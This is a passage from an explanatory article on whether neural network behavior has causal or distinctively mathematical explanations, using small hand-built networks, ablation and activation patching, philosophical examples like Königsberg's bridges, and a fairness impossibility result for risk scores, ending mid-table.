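# Non-causal and mathematical explanations of neural network behavior

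## Explaining a neural network with and without causes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer, and the trained network often behaves in ways that its makers did not specify and cannot easily explain. Most explanations of that behavior are causal. They describe which parts of the network acted on which others, or which features of the training produced a certain tendency. Some facts about networks seem to have non-causal, mathematical explanations, such as a proof that no choice of weights could accomplish a given task. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether non-causal explanations exist, mostly using examples far simpler than a neural network.

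### What a network is and how training changes it

A network consists of units in layers. The first layer holds the input, written as numbers. Each unit in a later layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, makes a simple adjustment to the sum, and passes the result on. A common adjustment replaces any negative sum with zero. The last layer holds the output.

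Two inputs and two middle units are enough to show this at work. Let each input, x₁ and x₂, be either 0 or 1, and let the task be to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. These weights do it:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The first middle unit, h₁, equals the number of inputs that are on. The second, h₂, is zero unless both inputs are on, in which case it subtracts 2 from the output. For the input (1, 1) the result is 2 − 2 = 0, as the task requires.

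Training is the search for weights like these. It usually starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size.

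A simple example is a network with one weight, w, that outputs w times x. It has one training example, x = 2, for which the right answer is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.05 the weight moves from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Large networks are trained the same way, but with billions of weights updated at once, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

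A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will perform well on other cases, because a network with enough weights can fit its examples without learning anything that applies beyond them. Researchers therefore test the trained network on data they held back from training. Good performance on such data is called generalization.

### Three questions about one behavior

Someone who asks for an explanation of a network's behavior may want to know why the network gave a particular output, why the trained network uses a particular procedure, or why networks trained in the same way tend to behave as they do. Each question has a different explanandum, or fact to be explained.

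The small network above shows how far apart the questions are. Why did it output 0 for the input (1, 1)? Because h₂ came on and took 2 away from the count. That answer is complete as far as it goes, but it leaves open why the network works by counting and correcting, since it could have done the same task differently:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

In the difference network, h₁ responds only when the first input alone is on, and h₂ only when the second alone is on. This network gives the same output as the counting network on all four possible inputs. If training produced the counting network, explaining why requires examining the random weights it started from, the training examples, and the path that gradient descent took. Suppose a researcher trains a thousand such networks from different random starts and most of them end up counting. This is a fact about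 the population of networks, and even a perfect description of any one of them would not explain it.

Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, makes it easy to mix these questions up. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is often unclear whether an observed behavior comes from individual neurons (units), interactions between layers, optimization, training data or some combination. This is partly because the question is ambiguous. Neurons and layers are natural places to look for the source of one particular output, while data and optimization matter more for why a network came to have its procedure. Specifying the question narrows down what could count as an answer, although a real network's many layers and long training history still make it difficult to find one. In line with this, *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) concludes from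 a survey of the philosophical literature that different types of explanation may be best for different explanatory goals.

### Causes and interventions

A causal explanation describes what brought about the thing it explains. To tell a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect, many scientists and philosophers use the idea of an intervention, a change made to one part of a system from outside to see what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out a version in which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E.

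The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer to work out what an intervention has to be. A change in air pressure moves the barometer's needle and also brings on a storm, so certain readings and storms go together. But if an experimenter sets the needle by hand, choosing its position at random, the readings no longer go with the storms, which shows that the reading does not cause the storm. The randomness matters because an experimenter who set the needle to match the air pressure would find the old pattern intact and might draw the wrong conclusion. Drug trials can mislead in a different way, because taking a pill may speed up recovery through a placebo effect even if the drug in the pill does nothing. A proper intervention is what the entry calls "surgical", meaning that it changes one thing and anything else changes only as a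 result.

Neural networks allow surgery of this kind to a degree that patients and weather do not. A researcher can run the network on an input, hold the output of one unit at zero, leave every weight and every other incoming number alone, and compare the results. Researchers call this switching off, or ablating, the unit. Here is what happens when someone switches off h₂ in each of the two small networks:

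| Input (x₁, x₂) | Both networks intact | Counting network without h₂ | Difference network without h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The intact networks produce the same outputs, but the intervention distinguishes them. In the counting network, h₂ affects the output only when both inputs are on, while in the difference network it does so only when the second input alone is on. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks into parts and their causal roles, builds on results of this type.

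The results of switching off a neuron are harder to interpret in large networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that the obvious parts of a network, such as neurons, often don't correspond to meaningful roles, so switching off one neuron may disrupt several functions or only part of one. Zero can also be an unusual value for a unit, in which case some of the damage comes from giving later layers a value they rarely receive. Researchers therefore often substitute the unit's average value or its value on a different input.

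The same test applies to training. A researcher can remove some training examples or change the random starting weights, then retrain the network and see whether it still ends up with the same procedure. So an explanation of how a network acquired its procedure, or of what a class of networks has in common, can be as causal as an explanation of a single output.

### Mathematics that keeps track of causes

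Causal explanations can also use mathematics. In an example that the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger made famous, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ on level ground when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. A 10-meter pole, for instance, casts a shadow of about 17.3 meters when the sun is at 30 degrees. The calculation requires trigonometry, but the explanation rests on the physical facts that light travels in straight lines and the pole blocks some of it. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow. The same formula can be used to calculate the pole's height from its shadow, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains why the pole is that tall.

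Much of science uses mathematics in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) gives the 75-year period of Halley's comet as an example, and remarks that nearly everyone can admit that mathematical tools are excellent for tracking causes. The same is true when the mathematics is harder. Marc Lange's *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013) describes how physicists derive the strength of the electric field at a given distance from a long, evenly charged line. They add up the contributions of all the segments of the line, and they need the fact that a certain integral of the cosine equals exactly 2 to get the right sum. Lange still counts the explanation as causal, because it works by describing the causes of the field and how their contributions combine.

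### Strawberries and bridges

Two other examples have become the standard candidates for an explanation in which mathematics does something more than keep track of causes.

In the simpler example, which Lange adapted from earlier work, a mother tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. The same fact explains both why she failed this time and why she fails every time, regardless of the order in which she hands the strawberries out or how patient she is. Saatsi (2018), in *A Pluralist Account of Non-Causal Explanations in Science and Mathematics*, points out that the outcome would be the same even if the causal laws at work were different, so long as strawberries remained separate things that do not spontaneously split in two, an assumption built into the question of why she fails.

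The other example is a puzzle from the Prussian city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad. The city lay on both banks of the river Pregel and on two islands, and seven bridges joined these four pieces of land. The puzzle was whether anyone could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, without using a boat or turning around halfway across a bridge. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Leonhard Euler presented his solution on August 26, 1735, and it appeared in print in 1741.

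His argument depends on whether each piece of land has an odd or even number of bridges. Suppose such a walk exists, and pick a piece of land where it neither starts nor ends. Each time the walker arrives there by one bridge, she has to leave by another, so one visit uses two bridges and two visits use four, as the mathematics magazine Plus explains. Since the walk uses every bridge exactly once, this piece of land must have an even number of bridges. Only the land where the walk starts and the land where it ends can have an odd number, so at most two pieces of land can. In Königsberg, one island had five bridges, while the other island and the two banks had three each. All four had an odd number, so no such walk exists.

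The same failure could instead have had an ordinary causal explanation. Lange suggests that people might always have turned the same way after a certain bridge, or that someone might have stood ready to shoot anyone who tried to cross. Either obstacle could be removed, but Euler's argument applies to every attempt by anyone.

Both examples contain causes. The mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, so the number of strawberries passes the intervention test, and Lange himself accepts that it was among the causes of her failure. Removing any one bridge in Königsberg would have turned two of the four odd numbers even and made the walk possible. Wartime bombing and later road building have since left five bridges at the old sites, and a walk that crosses each of them once is now possible if it starts on one island and ends on the other.

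Whether a walk can cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once follows mathematically from their layout, so nobody can intervene on that link, whereas the link between a flagpole and its shadow depends on how light happens to travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers use this difference to separate causal from non-causal explanations. Failures of neural networks can differ in the same way. If a network fails at a task because training stopped too early, more training will fix it, but if no weights in a network of that design can perform the task, every training run will fail, whatever the data.

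There are four competing views about what explains in such cases. Some philosophers, including Michael Strevens, hold that only causes explain. They treat the mathematics of the bridges as an abstract description of the causal influences that limit where a walker can end up. Lange holds that some facts have a distinctively mathematical explanation, which shows that they are more necessary than causal laws could make them. Saatsi holds that an explanation shows what the outcome depends on, causally or not, by showing how it would have differed if the strawberries, the bridges or the design of the network had been different. The fourth view, which comes from statistical physics, is that we can explain behavior shared by many different systems by showing that the details in which they differ make no difference to that behavior.

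## The view that only causes explain

The philosophers David Lewis and Wesley Salmon both held that to explain an event is to say something about its causes. According to *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?* (Jha, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), Lewis required an explanation to give some information about the event's causal history, while Salmon required it to show how the event fits into the causal structure of the world.

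Lewis's requirement is so easy to meet that even a piece of arithmetic can meet it. Lange grants that we learn something about causal processes from the indivisibility of 23 by 3, namely that none of them ends with 23 uncut strawberries in three equal shares. A follower of Lewis can therefore count the mother's failure as causally explained. Lange replies that the arithmetic does provide this information but does not explain her failure by providing it. The two sides can agree on every fact about the strawberries and still disagree about which of those facts explains the failure.

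Salmon's stricter version requires a causal process to be able to carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. A scratch on a moving car travels with the car. A shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion at one spot on the wall disappears once the shadow moves on. Causal processes interact when they meet and one of them changes as a result, as when two particles collide.

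### Networks as mechanisms

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher applied these ideas to neural networks in 2021. According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, they argued that four existing accounts of scientific explanation, two of them causal, work for networks as they do for any natural phenomenon. A causal explanation of an output would describe how the units receive signals and pass them along their connections. On this view, a network's complexity can make an explanation harder to follow but does not stop it from being an explanation.

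Páez objects that causal talk of this kind is "purely analogical". The units of a network exchange numbers, and a number is not a physical quantity like momentum. Physical causes do operate in the chips that run the network, but he sees no way to match events in the circuits to steps in the network, and each run may use different circuits. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies Salmon's account to networks, since a number does not carry a mark through space. It is much less of a problem for an account based on interventions, because switching off h₂ in the counting network causes a real change in what the computer prints for (1, 1). Páez himself thinks this second type of account would have suited Erasmus and his co-authors better.

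Some philosophers who favor mechanistic explanations would still object that a proper mechanism has physical parts, which a description of a network leaves out. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, replies that such a description is a "mechanism sketch", an explanation that deliberately omits some structural detail. Electronic or mechanical parts could carry out the same computation, so what they are made of seldom matters, except when speed counts, for instance if the chip in a self-driving car is too slow to recognize an obstacle in time.

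Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, whose work Rabiza builds on, argue that as AI systems become more complex, researchers should study them the way biologists study organisms, by asking how the parts work together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) takes a similar view. On this view, an explanation has to identify the parts of a network, their effects on one another and the organization that lets them produce the behavior. Saying that a language model predicts the next word or multiplies matrices only redescribes it.

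### A definition with four conditions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns this outlook into a definition. It proposes that mechanistic interpretability is the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network alone. The network inside a chatbot takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The chatbot as a whole also has a rule for choosing among the words, and perhaps a search tool. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand is explaining the larger system, so the explanation does not count as model-level.

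An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. They also exclude an account of network training that relies on a hypothetical quantity called circuit efficiency.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. Correlations, purposes and general laws do not meet this condition. A forecast of ice cream sales from the number of shark attacks relies only on a correlation, and saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives only its purpose. The law that metals expand when heated does not explain mechanistically why a hot rod got longer, but the fact that its atoms vibrate harder and so move further apart on average does.

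Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss falsifiability separately. In its usual sense, the condition excludes any explanation that no possible result could count against. Their standard for a faithful explanation suggests a possible test, since it requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts to closely match the network's own values at every layer. Matching the outputs is not enough. For the input (1, 1), the two small networks both output 0, but the middle units of the counting network hold 2 and 1, while those of the difference network both hold 0, so an accurate account of one network would be false of the other.

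The definition marks out a field of research, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that work outside that field may be just as valuable. A proof that no network of a certain design can do a certain task would not count as mechanistic interpretability, because it describes no chain of causes, but it might still be an explanation. Anyone who thinks that only causes explain needs an argument beyond this definition to show that it isn't one.

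### Activation patching

Researchers can often train a second, smaller program to read a fact off a network's internal numbers. This shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

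Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information. It takes three runs:

1. The researcher gives a language model the text "The capital of France is", to which it answers "Paris", and saves the internal values from this run.
2. The researcher changes the text to "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin".
3. The researcher runs the Germany text again, but replaces the value of one component with the value saved from the France run.

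If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, the component carries information about the country and the rest of the network uses that information. The researcher then repeats the third run for other components to find the set that produces the behavior.

The small networks are simple enough to patch by hand. The first run uses the input (1, 0), for which both networks output 1, and the second uses (1, 1), for which both output 0. The third run uses (1, 1) again, but with one or both middle units set to their values from the first run.

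| Units patched | Output of the counting network | Output of the difference network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ | −1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the difference network, patching h₁ alone restores the original answer. In the counting network, patching either unit alone does not do this, and it produces an output that the intact network never gives. A researcher who patched one unit at a time there would learn that both units matter but would not find the answer stored in either. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in large networks because, as Millière and Buckner point out, these networks usually spread a concept over many neurons.

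### A complete proof that explains badly

For any output of any network, one explanation is always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation", and it consists of the whole computation written out from input to output. For the counting network and the input (1, 1), it is this:

h₁ = max(0, 1 + 1) = 2
h₂ = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1
output = 2 − 2 × 1 = 0

These three lines are a formal proof that the network outputs 0 for this input. The same kind of proof exists for a network with billions of weights, but it is too long for anyone to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that longer proof a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

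Others on the causal side disagree about whether a complete mathematical description of a network is an explanation at all. To explain why a network put an image in a certain class, Erasmus et al. would list the weights at every node, the connections and the input values, which is very close to such a description. Millière and Buckner say that a complete mathematical description would be "useless" by itself as an explanation of what a network does in a specific context. Páez objects that nobody can check whether such a list is true, because many settings of the weights predict equally well. That would be a problem for someone who had to infer the weights from the outputs. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a researcher who has the network can read every weight exactly and repeat every run, so the truth of the list is not in doubt.

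The list lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who connects understanding with the ability to recover many observations from a short description. The description must also be one that people can use, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The sentence "h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ corrects the count when both are on" covers all four inputs, whereas the three lines above cover only one, and the next input would need three new lines.

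Many of the values in a large network could also shift slightly without affecting the answer. The written-out computation of a single run doesn't show which ones, so a researcher has to change them and check whether the answer changes.

The full record of a neural network's computation is both a complete list of the causes of its output and a valid mathematical derivation of it, but it can still be a bad explanation. Someone who believes that only causes explain must therefore say which causes belong in the explanation. The natural answer is the ones that change the network's behavior when someone intervenes on them.

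### Whether mathematical explanations are causal ones in disguise

If only causes explain, the apparent mathematical explanations of the strawberries and the bridges must be something else. Jha and colleagues argue that they are either causal explanations in disguise or ordinary applications of mathematics. They say the disguised ones don't look causal because the causal facts have been moved from the answer into the question.

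Jha and colleagues illustrate this with honeycombs. Bees build hexagonal cells partly because natural selection favored bees that used less wax, and partly because a hexagonal grid divides a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. Lange calls this explanation causal because it includes selection. But if the question is why bees that build the most wax-efficient honeycombs build hexagons, the efficiency is already part of the question and only geometry is left for the answer. Lange calls that explanation distinctively mathematical. Jha and colleagues reply that he has only moved the causal fact elsewhere.

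Another of Lange's examples is that there are always two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature. Suppose you travel halfway around the equator, tracking how much warmer it is where you are than at the opposite point. If the difference starts at 5 degrees, it ends at −5, because the two points have changed places. The difference changes without jumping, so it must pass through zero, where the two temperatures are equal.

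This explanation depends on the temperature having no jumps. Jha and colleagues point out that this is a contingent physical fact, and experiments have found jumps where a liquid meets its vapor. With jumps, two such points may still exist, but nothing guarantees it, so the necessity comes partly from physics. Lange treats a similar case differently, saying that the bell-shaped spread of a diffusing gas has a causal explanation because the symmetry behind it results from the motion of the molecules. Jha and colleagues see no relevant difference between that symmetry and the continuity of temperature.

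Defenders of this view allow that some physical facts are mere background. If someone cuts a closed loop that contains a certain knot, nobody can ask how to untie the knot, because it no longer exists. The bridges of Königsberg could bend or crack and Euler's argument would still hold. The temperature example is different because if temperature did not vary continuously, the question would still make sense but the answer would no longer work.

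For cases like the bridges, they rely on a dilemma. The fact that 23 is not divisible by 3 can be restated as a fact about 23 objects, and then about 23 strawberries and three children. If adding these details turns arithmetic into a special kind of scientific explanation, then nearly every application of mathematics can become one, including the calculation of an electric field that Lange calls causal. If it does not, there are no distinctively mathematical explanations. Lange gave them some support in his reply to Carl Craver and Mark Povich, who had argued that his account allows explanations to run backwards. He roughly agreed that even the flagpole's shadow has a distinctively mathematical explanation once the question includes all the physical facts.

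A simple network can test the argument. Suppose a network turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, adds the lists together, and passes only the total to its later layers. However it is trained, it will give the same output for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum.

The question contains a hidden causal fact, because the explanation assumes that the computer adds exactly. Real computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. In the standard 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6. The two sentences could produce very slightly different totals, and later layers could in principle magnify the difference. The assumption of exact addition plays the same role here as the assumption of continuous temperature does in the equator example. If a defender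 of the mathematical explanation replies that the network is an abstract function, which adds exactly by definition, then the fact to be explained is itself mathematical, and the dilemma applies.

The argument is right that mathematics alone does not guarantee what a physical computer will do, but it does not show that the explanation is entirely causal. A second network on the same chip, with the same rounding, that also records the position of each word can learn to tell the sentences apart. Both networks rely on the chip's arithmetic, so the arithmetic cannot be the reason that only one of them fails. The reason is the design, which counts as a cause because an engineer can change it. But explaining why this design fails whatever its weights are also requires the fact that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, which no engineer can change. Jha and colleagues allow for this,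 since they conclude that such explanations are "mixed" and leave open how the mathematics contributes.

### Whether large networks have separable parts

A mechanism has parts, and a large network may not have any that researchers can usefully separate. Rabiza, who favors mechanistic explanation, takes this objection seriously. Complex networks often resemble systems in which each component's behavior depends heavily on many others, so nobody can say what one component does without describing much of the rest. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has argued that a map of a network's components helps little when they are tiny, simple and very numerous. Daniel Kostić goes further and considers a mechanistic explanation of such a system practically unattainable.

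The mechanists reply that neurons are the wrong parts to look for. Rabiza's best example is a study at OpenAI by Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2021) of a group of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They traced the connections back to the input and worked out how earlier layers detect short lines and combine them into curves. Then they set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their account. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. This is strong evidence for their account, because a badly mistaken one would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

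Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) analyzed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a list of more than 4,000, including one for Hebrew text and one for DNA sequences. A human judge who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Activating a feature also changed the model's behavior in predictable ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that this method assumes from the start that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. The features it finds are therefore weak evidence that the network is organized that way.

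Both studies were small. The OpenAI team explained a family of 10 neurons in a network with more than 5 million weights, and the Anthropic team studied a one-layer model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Rabiza concludes that success with small models does not guarantee success with large ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's assessment in 2025 was also cautious. Their example of an explanation that matches a network layer by layer concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some other explanations match less well, they write, and replacing part of a network with one of these explanations of it noticeably changes the network's performance. They also think the whole field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, for which they offer no argument. Its weaker form holds that people can understand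 most of the important behavior of systems like these.

Rabiza suggests that when a network cannot be divided into parts, researchers should consider explanations based on the overall pattern of its connections. Causal explanation would still be possible, because some interventions, such as retraining a network on different data, do not require separable parts. But such a causal explanation treats the network as a single object, so it lacks the detailed account of the network's internals that made the mechanistic approach attractive.

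## The view that mathematical necessity explains

Someone may be able to prove something about every network of a given design even if nobody can divide such a network into useful parts. Marc Lange's account offers a reason to count such a proof as an explanation of what a physical machine does. Lange calls an explanation causal if it works by describing the causes of an outcome or, more broadly, some of the world's causal relations. A distinctively mathematical explanation instead relies only on facts that either are more necessary than ordinary causal laws or belong to the task or arrangement that the question is about.

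### Degrees of necessity

Lange takes arithmetic to be more necessary than the law of gravity because it would still have held if gravity had been different. A loose apple has to fall, but only because gravity works as it does. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, and in 1917 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest worked out that if it had weakened with the cube instead, the planets would eventually have hit the sun or escaped from it. Even then, 23 would not have been divisible by 3. Lange places Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, between arithmetic and the law of gravity. Ehrenfest's argument depends on this law still holding when gravity changes, but the law is not a truth of mathematics.

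A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the weight of another, illustrates the purpose of this ranking. When both pendulums swing in the same vertical plane, two angles describe the system's position. The simplest version has four positions in which it would stay at rest, because each arm can point straight down or straight up. A physicist can explain these positions causally by calculating the forces on the two weights.

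One can also show that a double pendulum must have at least four resting positions without knowing the forces on it. Each of its two angles runs around a circle, so the possible pairs of angles form the surface of a doughnut. If each point on this surface is given a height equal to the pendulum's potential energy in that position, the pendulum can rest only at a peak, a valley or a pass (where the ground rises in one direction and falls in another). On a doughnut, the number of passes always equals the number of peaks plus the number of valleys. There must be at least one peak and one valley, so there are at least two passes and at least four resting positions in total.

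This argument also covers double pendulums with lopsided weights or with springs attached. It uses Newton's second law to equate rest with the absence of a net force, but Lange still counts it as non-causal because any possible force would obey that law. He then asks why two very different double pendulums both have at least four resting positions. Calculating the forces on each pendulum would give the right answer for both, but the agreement would look like a coincidence, and the doughnut argument shows that it isn't one. Researchers often ask similar questions about neural networks, such as why networks with quite different weights all fail at the same task.

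### What the question takes for granted

A critic could object that the explanation is partly causal, because the bridges stay up during a walk thanks to the properties of stone and timber. Lange replies that anyone who asks why nobody could cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once already takes their arrangement as fixed. If a bridge collapsed halfway through a walk, the walk would no longer count as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges.

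The same reply is available for the network that adds up its words and cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If rounding errors separated the two sentences in some run, it would not count as a run of a network that adds. Jha and colleagues would object, as they did about the honeycomb, that this only moves a causal fact into the question. Lange does limit which facts can be moved there. They must be part of what people mean by the thing being explained, and any other fact the explanation uses must be more necessary than a causal law. This rules out the argument that planets have elliptical orbits because each orbit consists of points whose distances from two fixed points add up to the same number, and any such curve is an ellipse. The second premise is mathematically necessary, but the first is neither more necessary than a causal law nor part of what people mean by a planet's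 orbit.

Sometimes it is unclear what a question presupposes, and therefore whether its answer is a mathematical or a causal explanation. If someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air, more of them will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical at any moment, because there are many horizontal directions and only two vertical ones. Lange thinks this explanation is mathematical if the question is why an even throw produces such an uneven result. If the question is only what caused the result, the explanation is causal, because the evenness of the throw is one of the causes.

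An explanation can also mention a cause without being causal. One cause of the mother's failure was that she had three children, but the mathematical explanation cites this fact because it makes success impossible. Lange points out that the arithmetic would rule out an equal division even in a process that isn't causal. For example, 23 spots of light drifting across a wall could not gather into three equal groups, although a moving spot of light is not a causal process in Salmon's sense.

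### Cicadas and honeycombs

Some cicadas emerge from the ground only every 13 or 17 years, and both numbers are prime. Some biologists have proposed that a prime cycle helps them avoid predators that also come in cycles. A cicada with a 12-year cycle would meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged, whereas a cicada with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once every 52 years. The philosopher Alan Baker presented this as a mathematical explanation of a biological fact.

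Lange disagrees, because the explanation describes the natural history of cicadas, namely that predators with periodic life cycles existed, that avoiding them was an advantage, and that a prime cycle had no drawbacks large enough to cancel the advantage. The number theory helps to describe what natural selection acted on. Lange therefore narrows the explanandum to a fact that number theory explains without any history, which is that cicadas with prime cycles tend to suffer less from such predators than cicadas with other cycles do.

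Lange narrows the honeycomb case in the same way, to a fact about wax and equal cells that is just an instance of a theorem Thomas Hales proved in 1999. If he counted the broader explanations as mathematical because they have a mathematical part, he would have to count many others too. For example, a weightless drop of liquid settles into a sphere partly because a sphere has the smallest surface for its volume, but most of that explanation concerns the forces between molecules.

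The same narrowing applies to explanations of neural networks. The full explanation of why language models track each word's position is historical, and it is that people tried various designs and kept the ones that worked. Mathematics explains only the narrower fact that a network that just adds up its words cannot respond to their order.

### Whether a network is the kind of thing that has causes

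In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, there are no causes in a machine-learning system. Textbooks introduce such a system as a function that a training procedure fits to examples, and Buijsman thinks people who ask for explanations want to understand this function. He also draws on recent philosophy of software, in which several authors treat a program as an abstract object that someone creates for a purpose. The counting network, for instance, isn't tied to any particular chip, since it can run on a phone or a supercomputer, or a person can work through it with a pencil. If a computer running it printed 1 for the input (1, 1), we would say the computer had made a mistake, and the network's output for (1, 1) would still be 0.

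Unlike Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, Buijsman assigns the causal processes to the particular computer and not to the network. On his account, researchers can still change an input or a weight to find out how the function's output depends on other things. He thinks the direction of that dependence comes from the order in which a program carries out its steps.

An earlier argument added mathematical explanations to causal ones without replacing them. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a competent job applicant named Nora whom an algorithm rejects. Most tools for explaining such a decision look for features of Nora, such as her age or the length of her previous jobs, that caused the rejection or tend to go with it. Kasirzadeh says that a full explanation also includes the mathematical structure of the network, which can take account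 of Nora only through features that someone has turned into numbers. It also includes facts about statistics and optimization. For example, training searches for weights that minimize an error, and the standard method for calculating each step can be proved from the chain rule of calculus. She arranges these explanations in a hierarchy from the most general to the most specific and sees them as complementary.

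Much of this is causal by Lange's standard. Someone at the company may have decided that a good employee is one who stays a long time, and a different target could have led to a different decision. The chain rule is mathematically necessary, but training would have relied on it just as much if the algorithm had accepted Nora, so it cannot explain why she was rejected. Her rejection does follow by arithmetic from the weights and her numbers. But Nora does not take the weights for granted. They are part of what she wants explained, so the derivation fails for the same reason as the argument about elliptical orbits.

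One reply to Buijsman is that a physical machine rejected Nora, one that uses electricity, rounds its numbers and sometimes breaks. Buijsman accepts that a computer matches the abstract system only as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works, and he takes this as a sign that the two are different things. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a given question is about the computer or the abstract system. For example, an engineer who asks why the same model gives slightly different answers on two chips is asking about the machines.

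Buijsman's view also fits poorly with Lange's. Lange is concerned with explanations of physical facts, and he treats the explanation of theorems as a separate topic. If a network is a mathematical object, then facts about it are mathematical facts, and proving one of them does not show that mathematics explains any physical fact. A defender of Lange does better to say that the network is a physical machine and that the question takes the machine's design for granted.

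### Grimsley's doubts about both sides

Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that causal accounts of deep networks fail because the values in a network are so entangled that nobody can intervene on just one of them. This claim is too strong, since researchers can intervene on a single value with activation patching, even if the results can be hard to interpret.

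Grimsley also has doubts about non-causal accounts. In the Königsberg example, it is easy to see how the diagram of points and lines represents the city. For a network that sorts pictures of fruit, mathematics can describe how the network turns numbers into other numbers, but explaining how it tells strawberries from bananas also requires connecting those numbers to the fruit. Grimsley finds no clear account of that connection. He also considers the idea that simplified models provide explanations, but objects that a trained network is itself a model, so it would have to explain itself. He rejects systems that produce plausible reasons for a network's actions without examining the network. One such system learned to comment on another program's moves in the video game *Frogger* by imitating what human players had said about their own moves. Grimsley still considers non-causal accounts more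 promising than causal ones, but he thinks they need more work before they can explain a deep network.

The objection about fruit is good when the fact being explained involves the meaning of a network's outputs. It is much weaker when the mathematics only counts things, because what the mathematics represents is then as clear as it was in the Königsberg bridge problem.

### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every way

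COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating reoffended.

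Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected. Let p be the base rate, or the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating. For any group and any way of rating people,

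false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the ratings have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
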